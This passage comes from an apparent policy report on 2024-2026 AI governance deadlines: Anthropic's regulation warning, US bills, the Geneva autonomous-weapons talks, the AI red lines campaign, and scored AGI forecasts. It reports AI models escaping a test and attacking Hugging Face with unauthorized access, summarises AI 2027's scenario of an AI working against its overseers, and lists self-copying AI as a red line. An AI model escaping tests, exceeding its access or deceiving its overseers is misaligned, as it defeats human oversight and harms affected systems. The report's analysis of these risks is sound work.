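- Companies would have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

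Amodei thought that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

He also said Anthropic had not asked for this in 2024 because nobody then knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have required a lot of useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He had seen this with Anthropic's own policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. The explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's 2024 warning that late laws would be the badly designed ones. Amodei's answer is that transparency was the right law for 2024 and binding rules are right for 2026, which implies that the deadline applied only to the preparatory step.

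That step would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face even if every government had taken it. A requirement to publish a safety policy does not stop a model from breaking out of a test, and an incident report helps the authorities only after the incident. Governments could have met Anthropic's deadline and still needed more laws within three months.

Anthropic had said in October 2024 that the window for action was closing fast, but by June 2026 Amodei thought another had just opened. He wrote that clear evidence of AI's risks, early signs of economic disruption and a public backlash had together created "a unique window of opportunity", in which policymakers were unusually willing to act.

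### From voluntary reviews to three bills

At first, the federal government responded with voluntary measures. Under the June executive order, companies could choose to give officials access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before its release. The order created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the text quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

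Congressional committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. Solender (2026) treated this as a sign of how worried both parties had become, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Other senators wanted an AI kill switch or a ban on superintelligence. Senators said that none of these bills would advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

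At the White House on 29 September, six leading companies signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

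The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If the companies keep their word, much of the outside checking that Anthropic wanted in 2024 will come eight months after its deadline and without the force of law.

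Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development had trouble turning their money into victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but judged that the election results made strong AI legislation "much more likely".

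Trump can still veto it, as Revell pointed out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might reach 261 representatives and 56 senators. Even then, with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

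*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. None had become law by then. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards; independent organisations evaluate the models |
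| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside the companies; developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against others; the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three go well beyond what Anthropic requested in 2024, and in some respects beyond SB 1047. They also leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, a 2025 proposal in Congress would have overridden state AI laws for ten years, and a bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have done so for three, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

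### Did the window close?

If Anthropic's warning meant that the chance to pass targeted AI laws would be gone after eighteen months, it was premature. Legislators could still pass them in May 2026, and by December the political opportunity had grown. More voters cared about the issue, the bills were stronger, and the attempt to override the states had lost support. In 2024 *Transformer* had called SB 1047 the only viable path, but it was now publishing Hashim and colleagues' praise for three federal bills.

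The badly designed, hurried laws that Anthropic predicted have not been passed either. Some politicians did react hastily to the Hugging Face attack, but Congress has not passed their kill-switch bill. The delay may even have improved the proposals, because drafters could see what kinds of accident occur. Any improvement is only in drafts, though, and negotiations could still weaken them.

Anthropic's warning can also be read more strictly, because it said the window was closing for "proactive" prevention, which means acting before the danger is real. For cyberattacks, that window closed at about the time the company said it would. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 required companies to make disclosures and file reports but gave California no power to halt a model, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Only the EU had rules that went much further, and it could not enforce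 them until August, a few weeks after the attack. Any later law on AI hacking will come too late to be proactive, but a law could still come before the first serious biological attack, if one happens.

It is doubtful that a federal law would come soon enough, because its rules could take effect long after it passed. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the strongest of the three proposals, would take effect eighteen months after it became law. If Congress passed it and Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. In June 2026 Amodei thought that another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which puts it between June 2027 and June 2028. If he is right, most of the act's rules would start after the systems they are meant to control had arrived. However, the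 Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model.

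## Treaty deadlines for 2026: autonomous weapons and AI red lines

A law like SB 53 binds only the companies that do business in one place. Two campaigns have called for international agreements, both with a deadline of the end of 2026. The older campaign wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The newer one wants "red lines", meaning international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. As of early December 2026, governments have not reached either agreement.

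### How the weapons deadline arose

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Their examples included armed quadcopters that could search for and kill people who fit a certain description. They wanted a ban on such offensive weapons before an arms race began. Their forecast was about when the weapons would arrive, and it was loose, since any date before about 2035 would be less than two decades after the letter.

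In November 2017 the institute and Stuart Russell released "Slaughterbots", a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. Russell appears at the end and warns that such weapons can still be prevented but that "the window to act is closing fast". He gives no date.

In October 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked world leaders to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and to "conclude such negotiations by 2026", as quoted in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ICRC described the new rules as "a preventive measure". A year later, in a speech that the ICRC published, Spoljaric repeated the date and said the treaty should ban autonomous weapons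 that target people directly and restrict the others.

In 2023, Guterres asked governments to finish negotiations by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) instead gives that year as his deadline for launching them, an easier target that governments also missed.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal in August 2026. They wrote that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they also noted that even arms manufacturers wanted clearer law. But they still described the worst outcome as in the future, writing that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans on their own, as quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call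 for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

### The Geneva conference

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols cover particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years when they met in Geneva for a review conference on 16 November 2026.

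Most of the governments there wanted binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of them under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group and wanted the negotiations finished within a year.

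Russia and the United States opposed this. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

By the middle of the week, a clear majority backed a compromise under which members would negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed what happened to that text:

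| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
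| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. By two in the morning, the supporters had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia still refused to agree, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

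Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so its account of who was to blame is not neutral. But the other reports agree that a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but conceded that it could be seen as falling short, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The critics have the better case if the outcome is judged against the 2023 appeal, because governments had neither a treaty nor an agreement to negotiate one.

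### Why 98 states were not enough

Members of the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If a simple majority had been enough, 65 votes would have carried it. Suppose instead that each of the 128 members has only a 1% chance of objecting, and that they make up their minds independently. The chance that nobody objects is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

This is only an illustration, since real governments influence one another, but it shows how hard it is to get 128 governments to agree even on something nearly all of them like.

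Consensus also affects who has to compromise. If the talks had failed, the law would have stayed as it was, which suited Russia, so it could refuse every draft without losing anything. The supporters would have gained nothing, so they kept offering weaker texts until they found one that Russia would accept. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that allowed negotiations of any kind. If so, no wording could have saved the mandate. It is less clear whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock text if Russia had let it through.

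The extension gives the campaign two more years, but the experts must work by consensus too, so Russia or the United States can stop a binding text again in 2028.

One reason to accept such a rule is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would matter most if it bound the armies building them, and those armies are unlikely to obey rules their governments voted against. Russia had argued in an earlier working paper that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states, and a majority could not have forced it to change its position.

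But the convention has a poor record. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. That slightly understates its output, because members adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Governments that wanted stronger rules have sometimes negotiated them outside the convention, as with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia, China and the United States never joined. Spoljaric argued in the 2024 speech that such treaties save lives even when some states stay out, because they change what other governments buy and what the arms industry makes.

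So the supporters could still write a treaty without Russia's consent, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. That treaty would cover fewer armies, but the action Guterres requested remains possible after his 2026 deadline, at least in a reduced form.

### Preventing deployment and regulating use

Most of the recent civilian deaths from drones can't be blamed on the failure of more than ten years of talks in Geneva to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures that NPR reported, and semi-autonomous drones are also killing civilians in Ukraine and Gaza. But people still control these drones, often from far away, so a treaty would not have covered most of them.

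Because of the delay, governments probably lost the chance to ban autonomous weapons that target people before anyone had used one. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in 2020. The panel wrote that operators could program it to attack without a data link to them. It did not establish that a drone had chosen a human target and killed someone, and the manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 could attack without an operator's command. ABC News reported that by November 2026, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts, although no army had deployed them widely.

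This evidence doesn't show whether anyone has crossed the line Guterres and Spoljaric drew in August. Outsiders probably can't find out, because the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person approved the strike. Still, a treaty signed in 2027 would hardly be preventive in the sense the ICRC meant in 2023.

Whether it is too late to ban autonomous weapons before deployment also depends on which weapons count. Warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own since about 1980, so by 2015 it was already too late for some. The open letter allowed for this by calling for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons.

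| Option | Still available in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Ban all autonomous weapons before any army has them | No, and not in 2015 either |
| Ban those that target people before anyone uses one | Probably not |
| Ban those that target people before armies use them widely | Yes |
| Limit where, when and against what armies may use autonomous weapons | Yes |

Governments can also ban a weapon after armies have deployed it. Armies had laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most countries gave them up, and under the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Banning a weapon before deployment is easier, when possible, because no army has to give up a weapon that already works in battle. In 1995, governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them much.

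Autonomous weapons may be harder to ban once they are in use than mines or poison gas were. Inspectors can count shells, but a drone that needs an operator's approval today might not need it after a software update. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute also points out that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones. Rules on how the weapons are used would avoid part of the inspection problem. The laws of war already make commanders responsible for ensuring that attacks are lawful, and a treaty could specify how much control over the target, place and time this requires. Courts would still need evidence of what the commander knew, but inspectors would not have to search every drone for forbidden code.

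The 2015 forecast therefore did fairly well. The first disputed reports of such weapons in combat came within about six years, and even the ICRC now treats the technology as close. Russell's warning that the chance of prevention was closing fast also looks right. Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty. That deadline was too early if the goal was to regulate how armies use these weapons, and probably a few years too late if the goal was to ban them before first use.

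### The call for red lines

The second campaign started much later and asked for more. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which was released at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". They wanted an international agreement on red lines to be in operation by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

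More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research led to modern AI, and several people mentioned earlier in this report, such as Russell, Kokotajlo and Senator Wiener. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed too. More than 90 organisations also signed, including the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The list included 11 former heads of state and ministers, but the campaign needed people still in office, who could commit a government.

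The organisers didn't ask for any particular red line, because they wanted scientists and diplomats to work out the details, but they gave two kinds of examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or using it to kill without meaningful human control. Others concern what an AI can do, such as copying itself without permission or continuing to run after people have lost control of it. The campaign against autonomous weapons is separately pursuing the red line on killing without meaningful human control.

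They said they chose 2026 because waiting could leave less room to intervene, "both technically and politically". They cited an expert forecast that AI might be able to spread across the internet by itself as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. To show that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technologies, they gave examples including the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons.

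Those examples are good evidence that a treaty is possible, but weaker evidence that governments could reach one in fifteen months. Governments took more than a decade to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. The mine ban is the most encouraging precedent. Canada challenged other governments to write it in October 1996, and 122 governments signed it fourteen months later. But it did not take effect until 1999, and its supporters moved quickly partly because they went ahead without the biggest military powers.

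The organisers seem to have known that their headline request was ambitious. Further down the same page, they suggest that by the end of 2026 governments could propose a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers could announce negotiations on a binding treaty. Either would start a treaty process, but neither could enforce anything. As with Guterres's deadline, the headline request and these smaller goals should be assessed separately. Otherwise supporters could claim success because a treaty process had started, while critics claimed failure because the headline request had not been met.

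The organisers say they held six workshops in five countries within six months and met diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six concerns came up every time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the hosts had other priorities.

### What leaders signed instead

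The attack on Hugging Face in July moved governments more than any of the workshops had, judging by what their leaders wrote next. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available on the Finnish president's website. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and that industry, governments and society "must act now".

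They made three requests:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

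The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya were among the first to sign. As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

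The absence of the United States and China matters more than the length of the list, because nearly all the leading developers are based there. That same week, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But the next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards.

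A narrower group went further on 9 November, when six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the declaration published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the results that weren't sensitive. The companies also accepted independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign that day.

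The governments published slightly different texts. In the Canadian version, the signatories say they urgently need results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification". An enforceable red line would depend on verification, since no government will give up a dangerous technology for long if it can't check that its rivals have done the same.

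Neither document meets the red lines campaign's main request, because neither contains an enforceable prohibition. Both also fall short of the easier standard, which is opening treaty negotiations. The September leaders only asked UN members to explore an institution, and the Paris signatories promised a framework for cooperation. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline by either standard.

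Governments could still agree on red lines in 2027, and more of them seem interested than when the campaign began, so the deadline looks premature as a claim about politics. Some of the technical options may be gone by then. One of the campaign's examples is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Claude Mythos Preview has already found thousands of flaws, so it is too late to prevent the development of such models, and a rule would probably have to govern how companies guard and release them. As with autonomous weapons, governments that miss the chance to prevent a capability can still regulate its use.

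A treaty without the United States and China would also achieve less for frontier AI than for weapons. A country that signs the mine ban stops laying mines, whatever its neighbours do. But a promise by Norway never to build a self-copying AI would change little, because no Norwegian company was about to build one. To get around this, Aguirre proposes that countries shut companies out of their markets unless the companies meet basic safety requirements. The European Union already has some of this power under the AI Act, and American developers would not want to lose customers in Germany, Canada and Australia. The threat would work best on models that companies want to sell. It would have less effect on models that companies keep for their own research, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

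## Forecasts of transformative AI by about 2027 and how forecasters scored

The organisers of the red lines campaign chose their deadline partly because of an expert forecast that AI could be spreading across the internet on its own by 2027. Much of the urgency of 2024 and 2025 came from forecasts for about that year. Two of the best known were Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, and the scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025. As of 5 December 2026, the main dates in both are still ahead, so any score is provisional. But forecasters also made many smaller predictions for 2025 and 2026, most of which can be checked.

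### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to make AIs follow human intent even when they are much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company considered that a leak, an account repeated in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the 165-page series, so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast.

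Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" in an abstract reprinted in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He extrapolated from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when OpenAI's models had gone from roughly the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student. The computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added another half, for a combined factor of ten a year, or 10,000 in four years. He added the gains from "unhobbling", which means turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and work by itself, and expected another jump of the same size by about 2027.

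Unlike the growth rates, the school grades assigned to models could not be measured. The trend does not show that the next 10,000-fold increase will add as much ability as the last one did, or that a model one jump beyond a smart high-school student can do a scientist's job. Yet Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he thought models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He expected such models to speed up their own development, with superintelligence following soon after.

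The chapter titles in Rose-Hulman's lecture slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), suggest what Aschenbrenner wanted done first. They include "Lock Down the Labs" and "Superalignment", and the last big chapter, "The Project", is about an American government project to build AGI, which he expected by 2027 or 2028. In the security chapter, he also warned that within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China's government, and that nobody would be able to undo the damage.

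Those 24 months ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right. Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, which could be due to a leak or to Chinese researchers' own skill. By his standards, the companies did not secure their labs in time. As late as November 2026, Anthropic was delaying a training run partly to improve the security of its model weights.

Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast still looks bold, though much less so than in 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, places him "well inside the aggressive tail". In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. But the review also reports that the typical expert's date had moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, so most of the movement was towards Aschenbrenner's forecast. The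 review also lists Musk's forecast that AGI would come by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, whose argument about the point of no return appears at the start of this report, later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He already had a good forecast to his name. In 2021 he had written "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how AI would develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. (The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so he was a friendly judge.)

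*AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AIs to speed up its own research. OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In autumn 2027, its overseers learn that their best AI is probably working against them, and they must decide whether to go back to a weaker one they can understand. In one ending they race on and AI kills everyone within a few years, while in the other they slow down and people survive. *AI 2027* calls for no particular law, but its story implies that the company must slow down before it hands its research over to AIs it can't trust.

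Few of the people who cited 2027 seem to have noticed that it was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, not their average expectation. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 at publication. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every later year has a little less, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will still probably arrive later. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the authors published a clarification in January 2026 that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027. That is true, but putting the year in the title made it predictable that readers would take it for the forecast.

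In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which they didn't want to count so heavily. They thought most of their qualitative predictions were on pace.

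At publication, the end of 2027 was about 33 months away. At 65% of the pace, that much progress would take about 51 months, so the story would end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the projected dates to mid-2028 for the automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

The authors' personal forecasts moved in both directions:

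| When | Change |
|---|---|
| During 2025 | Later |
| February 2026 | Median for full automation of coding: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Earlier |
| Mid-2026 | Slightly earlier again |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had made their own estimates for the project in 2025, had expected superhuman coders later than the authors did because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The authors moved towards that view during 2025 but, in FutureSearch's words, "snapped back" in early 2026. The mid-2026 revision comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also reports somewhat more confidence in the authors' model. The authors were now forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

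These forecasters published each revision with their reasons and moved their forecasts towards the evidence, although revising often can look like evasion. Yudkowsky's revisions between 1999 and 2001 had all made his forecast less accurate.

Here is how some of the scenario's dated predictions compare with what happened. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do coding tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

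| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | On course for about six hours |
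| Full automation of coding | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

In late 2026, companies are earning far more than the scenario allowed for, but the models are far behind it on the measure that bears most directly on automating research. The scenario has them at three working weeks, or 120 hours, and they are at six hours, which leaves them more than four doublings short. In February they were almost exactly on pace. Each doubling in the scenario comes faster than the last, so models can match it for a year and then fall well behind.

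### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares gave no dates in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. In their view, developers can't choose an AI's goals precisely because they train it instead of writing it line by line. The AI will probably end up with goals nobody intended, and a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live.

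They refused to say when this would happen. They argued that the end of the AI race is easier to predict than its timing, just as we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but not where each molecule will go. They said a worldwide halt must come first. Under their treaty, governments would monitor all large collections of AI chips. Their suggested limit for unmonitored ownership was as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

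The book's warning has no date, so it belongs in neither tally. Governments have not agreed to a halt, but they still could. The prediction would fail if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive some years later. Without a date, the warning is more careful than the 2010 deadline but less helpful to someone deciding how fast to act. Soares has been blunt in public too. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported on a Berkeley conference where he gave a talk and Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise based on *AI 2027*. The report contrasted them with people who think AI is practically useless. Of these positions, only Kokotajlo's included figures that anyone could check a year later.

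### Most forecasters expected too little

Less alarmed forecasters have a worse record than *AI 2027*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and 80 were experts, many of them on AI or another possible threat to humanity. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

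The institute later set up a standing panel that questions experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined it in August 2025. On 24 October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by himself and others with 18 months of events. His comparisons include these:

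| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
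| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a survey in December 2024. The event was less than two years away, and the researchers' forecast was some 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

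In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, but someone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because its authors' newer estimate is that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted.

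He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new. He also misread how test scores grow. When a model improves at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects two more points will soon guess far too low.

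Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he was defending a 2025 article that people had said uncritically repeated the companies' hype. Most of the items are also tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

Forecasters also overestimated some technical progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people at the start of 2025 to predict the coming year. The AI Futures Project reports that the survey's respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, compared with an actual score of 81%, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

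### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Both forecasts for 2027 depend on AI making AI research faster. If it doesn't, superintelligence may still be far away even if models can write excellent code. Until 2026 the evidence for this speedup was poor. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with the tools of early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models did seem to speed programmers up, but the group no longer considered its trial method reliable. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* announced that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. That doesn't mean research was moving eight times as fast, since researchers also have to wait for experiments and computing power. Anthropic wrote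 "We are not there yet" about AIs that can design their own successors.

The most thorough attempt at a measurement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

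METR mainly measured progress with an index that combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

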